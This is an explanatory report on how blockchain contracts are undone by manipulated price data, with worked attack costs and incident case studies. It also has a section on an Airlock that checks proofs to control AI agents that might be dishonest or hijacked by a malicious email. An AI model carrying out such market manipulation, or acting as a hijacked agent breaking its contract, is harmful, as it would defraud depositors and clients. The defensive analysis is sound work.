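| 150-block arithmetic average | One block at 151 times the price | $20.7m |
| 150-block arithmetic average | Every block at twice the price | $36.4m |
| 150-block median | 76 blocks at twice the price | $18.4m |
| 150-block geometric average | Every block at twice the price | $36.4m |

The median is the weakest of the three averages against an attempt to double the price, but it resists larger distortions better than the arithmetic average does. Raising the price tenfold costs about $225m with a median and about $70m with an arithmetic average, which a single price spike can raise that far.

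A manipulated price in one block can raise a 150-block arithmetic average without limit but can lower it by at most 1/150, because a price cannot fall below zero. A lender that wanted to halve the average to seize a borrower's collateral would have to suppress the price for at least 75 blocks.

### The price of a slow price

A borrower can make a lot of money from the lag in an average price. Suppose the token's true price drops at once from $2,000 to $1,000. Five minutes later, the half-hour average is still $1,833. Anyone can then buy 500 tokens for $500,000, deposit them, borrow $687,500 and default, without manipulating the price. The opportunity lasts until the average falls to $1,333, 20 minutes after the drop. A longer window makes an attack more expensive, but it also prolongs these opportunities.

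People may be unable to step in while this happens. In *Vault as a credit instrument*, Zbandut and Goldstein (2026) observe that changes to the settings of programs that pool deposits and lend them out often take effect only after a fixed delay, so the operators cannot act at the moment of crisis.

Bai and colleagues try to reduce the trade-off. They estimate a median without storing every past price, which would be expensive on a blockchain, and combine estimates from windows of different lengths to reduce the delay. On 4.13 million prices from 2022 and 2023, their method cut the average price error by 15.3% and the delay by 49.3% compared with a TWAP. The method still assumes a limit on how many prices in the window an attacker can distort.

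### When the attacker controls consecutive blocks

The multimillion-dollar figures above are almost entirely losses to arbitrageurs. An attacker who can keep arbitrageurs out for a moment does not pay them.

Ethereum uses a lottery to pick which computer, called a validator, proposes each block. The lottery is weighted by stake, the deposit each validator has locked up. As ChainSecurity explains, anyone can see the results up to 64 blocks ahead, almost 13 minutes. A validator chosen for two blocks in a row can distort the price at the end of the first and put its own sale at the top of the second, before any arbitrageur can trade. Uniswap puts the cost at twice the pool's fee.

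In the example, the validator pays at most about $135,000 in fees for a spike that would otherwise lose $20.7m, and the half-hour average then stays doubled for the next half hour. The borrower with 500 tokens would gain $500,000, far more than the fees. But the borrower needs $22.6m for the 12 seconds between the blocks, which a flash loan cannot supply because it must be repaid within one transaction. Averaging thus restores the need for capital that flash loans had removed.

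ChainSecurity calculates that a validator with 0.15% of all stake, worth about $35m in August 2022, would draw two consecutive blocks every 62 days on average. A thief might find that slow. A borrower with a loan that runs for a year could wait for several chances, and would know each time a few minutes ahead. It might not need to draw both blocks either: ChainSecurity adds that controlling the second block is enough for an attacker who can pass its purchase privately to the proposer of the first. *Multi-block MEV* (2023) describes how an operator could sell a run of blocks to a builder, one of the specialist firms that assemble blocks for proposers. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order.)

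Runs of consecutive blocks by a single operator are common enough to matter. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) found that runs of two and runs of three each occurred several times a day, and that five operators accounted for every run of four or more. All five were large exchanges or staking services, which have much to lose from a public theft.

Operators may be able to improve their chances in the lottery, whose random number changes each time a proposer publishes a block. An operator that holds the last *k* places in a round of 32 can select among 2ᵏ possible draws for a later round by choosing which of those turns to skip. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) find that rewards for holding consecutive blocks, such as the profit from manipulating a TWAP, increase the incentive to do this.

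So far there is little sign of anyone systematically exploiting runs of blocks. Stichler's *Does multi-block MEV exist?* (2025) examined about 4.3 million block slots from September 2022 to May 2024. Builders won fewer consecutive slots than chance would predict. They also did not pay the much higher prices for later slots that he would expect if they were completing a strategy begun in earlier ones. His data omit about a tenth of blocks and any private agreements. Alpturer and colleagues also describe such strategies as weak on Ethereum today, but suggest that they could matter more if Ethereum's block-building process changes.

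A geometric average gives more protection here. The longest run Stichler found with the same validator and builder was 11 slots, long enough to manipulate ten recorded prices. Doubling a 150-block geometric average with ten prices would require raising each to about 33,000 times its true value, which would cost about $360m in a pool of this size.

The lender Euler nevertheless moved several of its markets from TWAPs to Chainlink's price feeds because of the risk from consecutive blocks, according to *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS*, a forum post that proposes a remedy.

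### When the token trades nowhere else

Arbitrageurs also need another market to trade in. In *Improved Price Oracles*, Angeris and Chitra (2020) prove that, under fairly general conditions, arbitrageurs have an incentive to bring a pool's price into line with a reference market. The proof assumes that this market exists and that the arbitrageur's own trades do not affect its prices. That is a reasonable approximation for ether, which trades heavily on many exchanges, but many small tokens trade in one pool and hardly anywhere else.

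Suppose the token in the example has no other market. When the attacker doubles the price, nobody can buy tokens at $2,000 elsewhere and sell them to the pool. Only existing holders can push the price back down, and they may be few or inactive. The attacker pays in $828,000 once, waits half an hour, and sells the tokens back, losing about $5,000 in fees. By then the average has doubled, and a geometric average would double too. If holders sell enough to bring the price back to where it started, the attacker loses about $243,000 and can stop there. Chaos Labs, a company that analyses risk for lending programs, likewise finds that a TWAP's resistance to manipulation depends on how much money is in the pool and how it is distributed across prices.

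Even without manipulation, the price in this market leads the program to lend too much. If the program seized the 500 tokens and sold them to the pool, it would receive 2,000,000 × 500/1,500, or about $667,000. It let the borrower take $750,000 because it valued each token at $2,000, which was accurate for one token but much too high for 500.

A committing party may be better able than any stranger to exploit a thin market. It may have issued the token, and its friends may be the only other holders. It may also have supplied most of the pool's money, which depositors can generally withdraw. If the borrower withdraws the 90% of the reserves it provided, the pool has $200,000 left, and doubling the price takes $83,000. A party that owns most of a pool also earns back most of the fees it pays to manipulate the price. A counterparty therefore needs to know who owns the pool and how large it is.

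### Reading several sources

A program can read several pools and take the median. Suppose one pool holds $1.6m and four others hold $100,000 each. If every pool counts equally, an attacker can double the median by doubling the price in three small pools, at a loss of about $36,000. If each counts in proportion to its size, the attacker has to move the large pool and loses about $194,000. Müller and colleagues prove that weighting by size is the best choice for a median whatever the distortion, provided the pools move independently. (If the attacker can unwind every trade in the same transaction, it again pays only fees.)

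The program can instead rely on people or companies that report prices. If it takes the median of seven reports, three dishonest reporters can submit any numbers and the result will still lie within the range of the honest reports. Four dishonest reporters working together can set the result. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* also suggests ignoring any report that is too far from the others.

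Reporters tend to be missing for the tokens whose pools are easiest to manipulate. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) notes that the companies that run Chainlink's feeds have little reason to cover minor coins. In 2022 the lender Inverse Finance lost money through manipulation of a minor coin that had no Chainlink feed.

Park and colleagues propose an oracle that returns a range of prices on which enough sources agree, instead of a single price. If someone manipulates one source and the sources no longer overlap, the range can be empty, and a program could stop lending in response. Their guarantee depends on knowing an upper limit on how many sources an attacker can control.

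### Paying reporters to lie

Manipulating a reported fact means corrupting the people who report it. *STAKESURE* (2024) sets out a test for the security of a blockchain that depends on deposits, and notes that researchers have applied it to Augur, a prediction market that settles bets by vote, and Kleros, which uses token holders as jurors. The system is safe while

cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

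The left side is the least any attacker must spend, including bribes and lost deposits. The right side is the most any attacker could gain, including winnings from bets placed elsewhere on the consequences.

Suppose each of the seven reporters has posted a bond of $1m and loses it for a false report. An attacker needs four of them to control the median and must offer each at least $1m, so corruption costs at least $4m. A borrower that would gain $500,000 from a false price has no reason to try.

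But the same seven reporters may serve many contracts. Angeris and Chitra note that prediction markets such as Augur are meant to be a single source for arbitrarily many contracts. If each contract offers a gain of $500,000 from the same false report, eight contracts offer $4m, which equals the cost of corrupting the reporters, and a ninth makes corruption profitable. As with the supplier's index, the total gain grows with each contract while the cost stays the same. Bonds help less here because each reporter loses only one bond however many contracts the false report affects, whereas a party that breaks ten of its own promises can lose ten.

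Corruption is harder when the nine gains belong to nine different parties, as they may, because those parties would have to find each other and agree on who pays. An attacker can avoid the negotiation by taking out all nine loans itself. A party with one modest promise is therefore the least likely to corrupt a large set of reporters, and a firm that has made hundreds of similar promises on one feed is a much greater danger.

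The bond also adds to the cost of a false report only if somebody can show that the report was false. Outsiders can check a reported market price against other exchanges. When token holders vote on a disputed fact, the majority's answer is the only official record, so a corrupt majority takes the honest minority's deposits. The attacker's cost is then the fall in value of its own tokens once people stop trusting the system, which can be much less than it paid for them. An attacker that buys $5m of tokens to win a vote loses $2m if they fall by 40%.

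Bribing voters can cost even less. Suppose voters in the majority earn 10 and voters in the minority lose 100. A briber promises 111 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if the true answer wins. If the true answer wins, a voter who lied gets 11 and an honest voter gets 10. If the false answer wins, a voter who lied gets 10 and an honest voter loses 100, so lying is better either way. If every voter reasons this way, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing. This is called the p + epsilon attack. The briber still needs enough money to make the promise believable, and can do so by putting the money in a smart contract.

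Angeris and Chitra describe how voting systems often let certain users challenge votes. But a challenge delays the answer, and a lender that must sell collateral within minutes cannot wait for it.

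## Theory: formal tests of whether outside data can undo a contract

The manipulation-cost calculations cover attacks that somebody had already thought of. A formal test covers every sequence of actions available to an adversary in a mathematical model of the system. Researchers have built such tests for blockchain contracts that depend on other contracts, and more recently for AI agents that act through tools in the outside world.

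### Comparing the blockchain before and after

In *Clockwork Finance* (2023), Babel, Daian, Kelkar and Juels used maximal extractable value (MEV), here the most an adversary can gain by sending and ordering transactions, to define when a new contract is safe to add. Write *S* for the blockchain's current state, Δ for the new contract, and *S* | Δ for the state once somebody has deployed it. For a chosen tolerance ε, the contract is ε-composable with *S* if

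MEV(*S* | Δ) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(*S*).

If an adversary could extract $1,000 before the deployment and ε is 0.05, the contract passes if the adversary can extract no more than $1,050 afterwards. If ε is zero, the contract fails if that amount increases at all. A contract that takes bets on a token's price and reads that price from a pool fails, because an adversary with enough money can move the pool's price and win the bet.

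Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, object to measuring MEV across the whole blockchain, because the total shows how much an adversary can take but not from whom. In their example, an existing contract holds one token and has a switch that can be moved only once. In one position, anyone can take that token, and in the other, anyone can empty a newly deployed contract that also holds one token. An adversary can extract at most one token, with or without the new contract, so the new contract is 0-composable even though its users can lose everything. The test can also miss a theft when the blockchain is large. If the MEV is already $10m, a new contract that holds $100,000 can lose all of it and still pass with an ε of 1%.

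The same baseline makes the test reject harmless contracts. An airdrop contract, which gives its tokens to anyone who asks, adds its whole balance to the MEV, so it fails for every value of ε if the MEV was zero before. A bet on a price that no adversary can influence also fails whenever the bettor has honestly won, because the formula counts the winnings as extracted value.

### Comparing the contract with itself

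Bartoletti and colleagues replace the blockchain-wide total with local MEV, which is the most that an adversary can make a chosen set of contracts lose. They also restrict which contracts the adversary may call. A new contract Δ has MEV non-interference if

MEV(*S* | Δ, Δ) = MEV_Δ(*S* | Δ, Δ).

The left side is the most that Δ can lose when the adversary may call any contract on the blockchain, and the right side is the most it can lose when the adversary may call only Δ. The airdrop passes because it can lose its whole balance either way. The contract next to the switch fails because it can lose a token only if the adversary can reach the switch.

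Local MEV counts what the contracts lose even if the adversary gains nothing, so it covers attacks meant only to cause damage as well as theft. It values every token at a fixed outside price that the adversary's trades do not change. Whether a contract passes the test may therefore depend on the prices chosen.

### A bet on a pool's price

In their worked example, a seller locks 10 ether in an option contract and promises it to the buyer if a token's price reaches 2 ether before a deadline. The contract reads the price from a pool of 600 ether and 600 tokens, which quotes 1 ether per token. An adversary with 301 ether

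1. buys the option for 1 ether;
2. pays 300 ether into the pool and takes out 200 tokens, which leaves 900 ether and 400 tokens and a price of 2.25;
3. exercises the option and collects the 10 ether;
4. sells the 200 tokens back to the pool for 300 ether.

The adversary finishes with 310 ether, a profit of 9. (The paper's printed sequence shows 20 ether collected and 320 at the end, but its code gives the figures used here.) The option contract loses 10 ether if the adversary can use the pool and nothing if it cannot, so it fails the test.

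An adversary with only 100 ether could not have done this, because bringing the price to 2 takes about 249 ether. Bartoletti and colleagues therefore define both a bounded-wealth test, in which the adversary has only the money in its accounts, and an unbounded-wealth test, in which it has as much as any attack needs. The unbounded version is more cautious. The earlier *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, 2023) justified it by the availability of flash loans. Flash loans do not help an adversary manipulate a price averaged over many blocks, so the unbounded version is pessimistic for such prices.

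Neither version accounts for the cost of the attack. The pool in the example charges no fee. With a fee of 0.3% on each trade, pushing the price to 2 and back would cost about 1.5 ether. An attacker would also pay 1 ether for the option, so a payout of 2 ether would leave them with a loss. An option with that payout still fails the test, because the test measures only the contract's loss. A counterparty that wants to know whether an attack would be profitable still needs to calculate the manipulation cost.

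### Why some combinations pass

The most useful sufficient condition is observational invariance. It holds when nothing the adversary does to other contracts changes what the new contract gets back when it calls them, including the values they return, the tokens they send and whether the call succeeds. A contract that keeps its money in a simple bank contract has this property, because other people's deposits and withdrawals do not affect its balance.

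Observational invariance guarantees non-interference against an adversary with unlimited wealth. If the adversary's wealth is limited, the proof also requires that tokens cannot flow from the other contracts into the new one, since the adversary might need those tokens for its attack. Observational invariance does not depend on token prices, but it is stricter than necessary, because a contract might fail it by copying an outside value that has no effect on how much the contract can lose.

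Bartoletti and colleagues apply the test to common contracts. In the table below, "passes" means non-interference holds for every state of that kind, and "fails" means they found a counterexample. An owner-set price is one that a single account posts and nobody else can change.

| New contract | Depends on | Limited wealth | Unlimited wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option | Pool price | Fails | Fails |
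| Option | Owner-set price | Passes | Passes |
| Lending program | Pool price | Fails | Fails |
| Lending program | Owner-set price and a fixed interest rule | Unsettled | Passes |
| Exchange | Any price source | Fails | Fails |
| Exchange | Owner-set price | Fails | Passes |
| Automated market maker | Nothing | Fails | Passes |
| Trade routers and arbitrage contracts | Other exchanges and lenders | Passes | Passes |

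The paper's table marks the unsettled case as a pass, but according to the text, the proof would require no token flows, which nobody can guarantee in that case.

Some contracts fail against a poor adversary but pass against a rich one, because the test checks only whether other contracts add to the danger, not whether the contract's own price is right. Suppose an exchange gives ten tokens of one kind for one token of another, although the two kinds are worth the same. An adversary with no money can collect a token from an airdrop and swap it for ten. The airdrop made this possible, so the exchange fails. A rich adversary already has the token and does not need the airdrop, so the exchange passes, even though it still loses nine tokens' worth.

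Trade routers and arbitrage contracts pass because they hold no money between transactions and so have none to lose. A customer who gets a bad price through a router loses money, but local MEV does not include that loss.

The lending example shows the same gap between the contract's losses and its users' losses. A borrower has deposited collateral worth 200 and owes 120. If the collateral's value falls below 144, anyone may repay the debt and take the collateral. An adversary sells 100 of the collateral tokens into the pool from which the program takes its price, and the price falls to a quarter of its earlier level. The collateral now appears to be worth 50, so the adversary repays the 120, takes the 200 and restores the pool. Under local MEV, this counts as a loss of 80 to the lending program. But the lenders have their money back, and the borrower loses the 80 despite having kept to the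 terms of the loan.

If the contracts that Δ depends on treat every caller alike, deploying unrelated contracts does not change the outcome against an unlimited adversary. An auditor can then examine only Δ and its dependencies. But two contracts that pass separately can fail together, so an auditor has to test a package of contracts as a whole.

### When the committing party is the adversary

The outcome of a formal test depends on which accounts the analyst treats as adversaries. Bartoletti and colleagues suggest using new accounts that appear nowhere in the contract's code or records. This normally excludes the committing party, because the contract has to record who made the promise.

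The option that reads an owner-set price passes the test, but the proof assumes that the owner is not an adversary. If the option's buyer also owns the price feed, the buyer can post a price of 2 and collect the 10 ether, so the contract fails. The same problem arises with the carrier that owns its thermometer.

A lending program also fails the test, as it should, if a borrower can inflate the price of the collateral, because the borrower can then take out more with the pool than without it.

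The test does not cover the option's seller, who made the promise. Suppose an outsider has bought the option and the token's price has really risen to 2.25 ether. The seller owes 10 ether as soon as the buyer asks. Instead, the seller sells about 25 tokens into the pool to push the price just below 2 ether, keeps it there until the deadline, and takes back its 10 ether.

Whether or not it uses the pool, the seller can remove nothing from the contract before the deadline and 10 ether after it. The two sides of the equation are equal both times, so the contract passes the test even though the seller escapes its commitment. Observational invariance also holds, because its definition compares only the adversary's own calls to the contract. The seller's call to recover its money never reads the price, and the manipulation works by making the buyer's call fail.

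The test therefore detects a party that breaks its promise by taking assets out of a contract, but it can miss one that does so by stopping assets from leaving, such as a borrower that props up the price of its collateral to delay a forced sale. Bartoletti and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that an adversary can freeze tokens in a contract without extracting them.

One remedy would be to measure the counterparty's loss. The analyst would then have to specify what the counterparty was owed, which depends on what the price would have been without manipulation. Bartoletti and colleagues considered a measure that excludes tokens that reach legitimate users, but rejected it because they could not find a good way to define who is legitimate.

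### Dependencies the model leaves out

The model contains only accounts, contracts and transactions. Outside data enters as a message from the owner of a feed, and the model does not represent how the owner arrived at it. Suppose the owner copies the pool's price into the feed every hour. An adversary who moves the pool's price also moves the feed, after a short delay. The option still passes the test, because it never calls the pool and the adversary never changes the feed directly.

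This matters a great deal for commitments about deliveries, weather or the quality of work. If someone packs a thermometer in ice, its misleading readings still arrive through the proper account, so the test detects no problem. For such promises, passing the test establishes only that strangers cannot alter the reading once it is on the blockchain.

### Proofs for each action of an agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) deals with commitments outside the blockchain, where an AI agent makes payments, sends documents and books services. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock and can reach the world only through tools that the contract lists. With every tool call, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps the contract's clauses. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof is wrong. A dishonest or hijacked agent can request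 a call that breaks the contract, but it cannot prove that the call complies.

The running example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit no more than €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model that both sides chose at signing. The agency wants to book a hotel that pays it a commission, but the hotel gets a 5. The Airlock returns the same 5 if the agent asks again, so no proof can justify the booking. An agent that has committed €900 also cannot book a room for up to €1,200, because the total might reach €2,100.

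The agent doesn't have to know exactly what a tool will do. Each tool comes with a model, which lists the states that the system might pass through during a call. The agent must prove the following:

If a state *s* satisfies the clauses and fits what the agent can see, then every state *s*′ that the model allows during the call also satisfies the clauses.

The model must allow at least one such state, because otherwise the statement would be true even of a call that the model does not describe. It must also cover changes that the call does not cause. Suppose a borrower's agent has promised that its collateral of 10 ether will stay worth at least $18,000. Ether trades at $2,000, and the model lets its price fall by at most $10 a minute. The agent can prove that a 15-minute call is safe, because the collateral would still be worth at least $18,500. It cannot prove this for a 25-minute call,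 when the collateral might be worth only $17,500.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, for every possible agent. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- the proof checker accepts only valid proofs;
- the models cover every state that can really occur during a call;
- the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and the Airlock's own routine actions preserve them;
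- the Airlock runs as its authors specified.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent, but somebody who manipulates an input can make the assumption about models false. If they drive the price of ether down by $300 in one minute, the agent's proof is still mathematically valid, but its model no longer describes the market.

### From compliance to safety

In this framework, compliance means that the clauses hold in the state they describe, and that state consists of what the tools would report. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the same report can fit different worlds. A hotel with a recorded rating of 8 might be pleasant, or it might have bought its reviews. They therefore need a correspondence, a relation that specifies which worlds each record can truthfully describe.

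Two conditions connect compliance to safety. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world. Adequacy means that the protection the parties want holds whenever faithful records satisfy the clauses. By the world-safety theorem, if the clauses hold at every moment and both conditions are met, the parties have that protection in the world itself. The logic is simple, but establishing the two conditions for a real contract is hard.

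Fidelity can hold even when prices are manipulated. Suppose a company provides a trading agent to a client. The contract lets the agent spend $100,000 of the client's money on a token, at no more than 1% above the latest price quoted by an agreed service. The service takes its price from a small pool of 20 tokens and $40,000. Each token is worth $2,000, and the company owns 25.

The company buys from the pool until the service quotes $4,000. The agent records the quote and buys the company's 25 tokens at $4,000 each, so the client pays $100,000 for tokens worth $50,000. Even if other traders immediately push the pool's price back down, the company loses only about $4,900 on the manipulation.

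Every proof in this example can be sound. The service did quote $4,000 at the recorded time, and the purchase was within 1% of that quote. Fidelity therefore holds, and it would hold however often somebody moved the price. Adequacy fails because the client wanted to avoid overpaying, and the clause guarantees only a price close to a quote.

The parties could redefine the record so that an entry of $4,000 means that the token is worth $4,000. Adequacy might then hold, but the record would be false, so fidelity would fail. They could instead agree that the client is entitled only to a price near the quote. Both conditions would then hold, but the client would have a weaker promise. Neither change in wording protects the client's money. A clause that requires several independent sources, or limits each purchase to a small share of the pool, might protect it by making the manipulation less profitable.

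Judgments raise the same difficulty. Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, which may be an AI judge, and the contract treats the expert's verdict as the truth. The family might still end up in a bad hotel that photographs well, even though the record of the AI judge's verdict would be accurate.

### Does isolating the agent bind the company behind it?

Isolation prevents the agent from sending the passport to an unapproved address, spending money without a proof, or collecting payment before it proves that the work is finished. The client can verify remotely which software the Airlock is running, so it does not have to trust the computer's owner. This is strong protection against a careless agent or one that a malicious email has redirected.

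The company remains outside the Airlock, where it can trade in the market the agent reads, own the hotel the agent wants to book, or pay for reviews the AI judge will see. In the framework, all of this counts as outside change. The guarantee holds for every possible agent, but it covers the company's conduct only as far as the tool models and the correspondence allow for it.

The Airlock does not prevent the company and its agent from coordinating, either. Both parties can read its log of readings and accepted requests, so the company can follow what its agent has done. The company may not need the log, because it built the agent. It could have made the agent buy at noon every Friday, and would then only have to move the price at that time.

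A cautious counterparty could demand tool models that allow for anything the company might do, including any change in price. The agent could then prove almost nothing that depends on the current price, and the Airlock would refuse most of its calls. A narrower model lets the agent work but leaves the counterparty relying on a limit that the company may be able to exceed. Even the widest model would not have protected the trading agent's client, because the clause referred to a recorded quote, and later market movements cannot make that record false.

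Ciliberto and colleagues develop the framework for one agent under one contract, so it does not address what the company might gain from other contracts that read the same input. They do have the parties review the evidence for the tools' fidelity at signing and record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. If no one is named as responsible for what the company does in the market, the client bears that risk.

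## Case reports of sound code acting on distorted data

In the recorded incidents, depositors in lending programs have usually borne the risk of distorted data. Somebody traded in the market where a program got its prices, forged the reports sent to it, or altered the thing that the reports described. The code mostly worked as written, and the few exceptions help to distinguish bad inputs from bad code.

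### bZx: two thin markets and one transaction

bZx, an early lending and trading program on Ethereum, lost its lenders' money twice in four days in February 2020. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, reconstruct both attacks from the blockchain's records.

The attack of 18 February worked through the price. bZx lent ether against sUSD, a token that tracks the dollar, and required collateral worth 1.5 times the loan. It read the price of sUSD from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. An ether was then worth 268.30 sUSD. In a single transaction, the attacker

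1. took a flash loan of 7,500 ether from bZx itself;
2. spent 900 ether on sUSD at Uniswap and Kyber, which pushed the price of an ether down to 106.05 sUSD on one and 108.44 on the other;
3. bought far more sUSD at the ordinary price from Synthetix, a third market that bZx did not read;
4. deposited all 1,099,841 sUSD as collateral and borrowed 6,799 ether;
5. repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381 ether, which Qin and colleagues value at about $635,000.

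| Market | Ether paid | sUSD received | What that sUSD was worth in ether |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniswap | 540 | 92,421 | 344 |
| Kyber | 360 | 63,583 | 237 |
| Synthetix | 3,518 | 943,838 | 3,518 |

The table, calculated from the prices in the paper, shows the cost of the manipulation. The attacker paid 900 ether in the first two markets for tokens worth 581, so moving the price cost about 319 ether, or roughly $90,000. The lenders lost 2,700 ether because they lent 6,799 against collateral worth 4,099. The attacker's profit was that 2,700 minus the 319, or 2,381 ether. At the true price, the same collateral would have supported a loan of only about 2,730 ether.

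Reading prices from two markets gave bZx little protection. According to Qin and colleagues' figures, bZx used whichever price valued the collateral lower, so the attacker had to move both, and did so for a few hundred ether. A median of all three markets would still have returned 108.44. Only a rule that used the lowest of the three valuations would have protected the lenders, but it would also have let an attacker trigger a forced sale by pushing down the price in just one market.

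The attacker could have taken more, which shows that the amount stolen in an attack is a poor measure of the amount at risk. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the best amounts to trade and took about 13 milliseconds to run. When they replayed the attack on a copy of the blockchain, a version that fit within the block limits of the time earned 4,167 ether.

The earlier attack, on 15 February, looked similar but resulted from a coding error. The attacker put up 1,300 ether at bZx for a leveraged bet against ether, and bZx sold 5,638 ether on Uniswap to place it. The sale was so large for that pool that bZx paid about three times the market price for the bitcoin tokens it received. The attacker, who had borrowed bitcoin tokens elsewhere, sold them into the distorted pool and eventually made a profit of 1,194 ether. bZx's lenders lost about 2,331 ether. bZx had a check that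 would have cancelled a trade that left the account with a negative value, but the code did not invoke it properly. An auditor reading *f* alone could have found this error.

Both attackers were strangers. An existing bZx borrower could have done what the second one did, with less sUSD to buy.

### Mango Markets: both sides of one bet

Mango Markets was a trading platform run by smart contracts. Its users could borrow against the value of their positions there, with no other security. In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, borrowed over $100 million, effectively everything on the platform.

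WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's account of the court's order, describes the method. Eisenberg opened two accounts and took opposite sides of a perpetual future on MNGO, the platform's own token. A perpetual future is a contract with no end date that gains or loses value with the token's price. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other exchanges. The price rose, and he borrowed against the gain in the account that had bet on a rise. Afterwards he sold the MNGO, the price fell, and he borrowed against the other account's gain too.

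Together, the two accounts gained nothing from the bet. Suppose each side held 100 contracts at $1 and the price went to $5. One account would show a gain of $400 and the other a loss of $400. If the program lends against the $400 and the borrower abandons both accounts, the loan is backed only by the borrower's own losing bet. If a different trader had held the losing side, that trader would have wanted to stop the price from rising.

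Four days later, Eisenberg wrote on Twitter that he had carried out a "highly profitable trading strategy" using legal trades in the open market. The people who ran Mango paused the platform.

This is the closest of the blockchain cases here to a borrower escaping his own promise, because the same man held positions on the platform, moved their price on outside exchanges and borrowed against them. The courts later had to consider whether he had promised anything.

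### Markets with nobody in them: YieldBlox and Tectonic

YieldBlox, a lending pool on the Stellar blockchain, accepted the token USTRY, worth about $1.05, as collateral. The pool's oracle reported a volume-weighted average price, which counts each trade in proportion to its size, so a tiny trade usually has little effect. If 10,000 tokens had traded at $1.05 during the oracle's window, one more trade of 0.05 tokens at $106.70 would have raised the average by about a twentieth of a cent.

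In February 2026 no such trades were there to dilute it. Halborn, a blockchain security company, reports that the only market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell, had withdrawn, and that nobody had traded for 15 minutes. The attacker offered USTRY for sale at a wildly inflated price from one account and bought 0.05 of a token from another. That trade made up the whole average, so the oracle reported about $106. The attacker then borrowed 61.25 million XLM, Stellar's own currency, and 1 million dollar tokens, which emptied the pool. (Halborn gives the offer price as 501 dollar tokens and the trade price as 106.7, without explaining the gap.)

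The attacker set the price by trading about $5 with itself. The collateral was the larger expense. At $106.70 per token, the attacker needed at least 96,000 tokens, really worth about $100,000, to cover a debt of $10.2 million. It would have needed more if the program lent less than the collateral's full value.

Halborn considers that the oracle worked as designed. It recommends that lenders require a minimum amount of trading before relying on a price, combine several price sources, and install circuit breakers, which stop a program when a price jumps too far. Any of these might have worked here, but a single inspection of the market while the market maker was still in it would not have.

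Tectonic, the largest lending program on the Cronos blockchain, had a similar weakness on a larger scale in 2026. It accepted its own token, TONIC, as collateral. According to SC Media's *Cronos network resumes activity after $74 million lending exploit*, an attacker raised TONIC's price a hundredfold and borrowed about $74 million in other assets within 20 minutes. At that price, TONIC normally worth $740,000 would have appeared to cover the whole loan, though the attacker must have spent more than that to move the price unless the market was nearly empty. Tectonic's holdings fell from $122 million before the attack to under $3 million afterwards.

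The code did not stop either attack, so people intervened. The organisations that validate Stellar's transactions froze $7.2 million of the stolen tokens, and the attacker ignored an offer to keep a tenth of the money if they returned the rest. On Cronos, the validators stopped the blockchain and restored it to its state before the attack. The security company PeckShield estimated that only about $6 million had left Cronos by then.

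This was good for the depositors, but validators who can reverse a theft can also reverse a payment that a program made correctly, which matters to any counterparty relying on a commitment program. On a smaller network with a few large validators, the commitment holds only as long as they choose not to interfere. A committing party with friends among them has a second way to escape its commitment, without manipulating any input.

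### Ostium: a price that no market produced

Ostium is a trading platform on Arbitrum, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. Its traders take positions at prices from outside data feeds, and a vault funded by depositors backs the trades. In July 2026 an attacker compromised the off-chain systems that delivered the prices, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). The attacker made illegitimate price reports pass as valid, then opened and closed large positions in quick succession and took $23.75 million from the vault.

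Someone who controls the price reports can profit without moving the market price. Suppose a trader opens a $10 million position at a reported price of $100, sends a report of $101, and closes the position. The vault owes the trader $100,000, although nobody has paid $101. About 240 rounds of this would take $23.75 million.

This was a failure of authentication, a program's check that a message comes from the proper sender. The price formulas for a pool do not apply, because the attacker never traded in the market that was supposed to set the price. A deeper market would not have made the asset safer, and averaging prices over a longer period would have helped only if the attacker ran out of time to forge reports. The manipulation cost was the cost of breaking into the delivery system, which a counterparty cannot determine from the blockchain.

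This resembles the theft of a key, but the attacker tampered with *x* itself, so the program correctly calculated a payout from a false price.

Ostium kept traders' collateral in separate contracts, which the attack did not reach. The company paused trading, promised at least 24 hours' notice before resuming and said it would publish a post-mortem. Meanwhile, the attacker had exchanged the money for ether and sent it through a mixer, a service that hides where funds came from.

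A platform that produced its own price reports could manipulate them much more easily than any thief, because it would not have to break in as the outsider did. Its main deterrent would be the risk that somebody would compare the reports with the market. Ostium's separate contracts would not have protected anyone from Ostium itself.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle

Sometimes the data is false even though every part of the system that delivers it works. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, ran daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris and settled them using readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport run by Météo-France, the national weather service.

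On the evening of 6 April 2026 the station's reading jumped by about 4°C, and on 15 April it jumped again. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on the 15th the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped sharply. The analytics company Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the rise.

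The contracts for the two days had attracted about $1.4 million in bets, more than double the usual volume. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one anonymous trader bet $119 on the temperature going higher and made $21,398 in profit. The odds implied about a half-percent chance of that outcome. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account.

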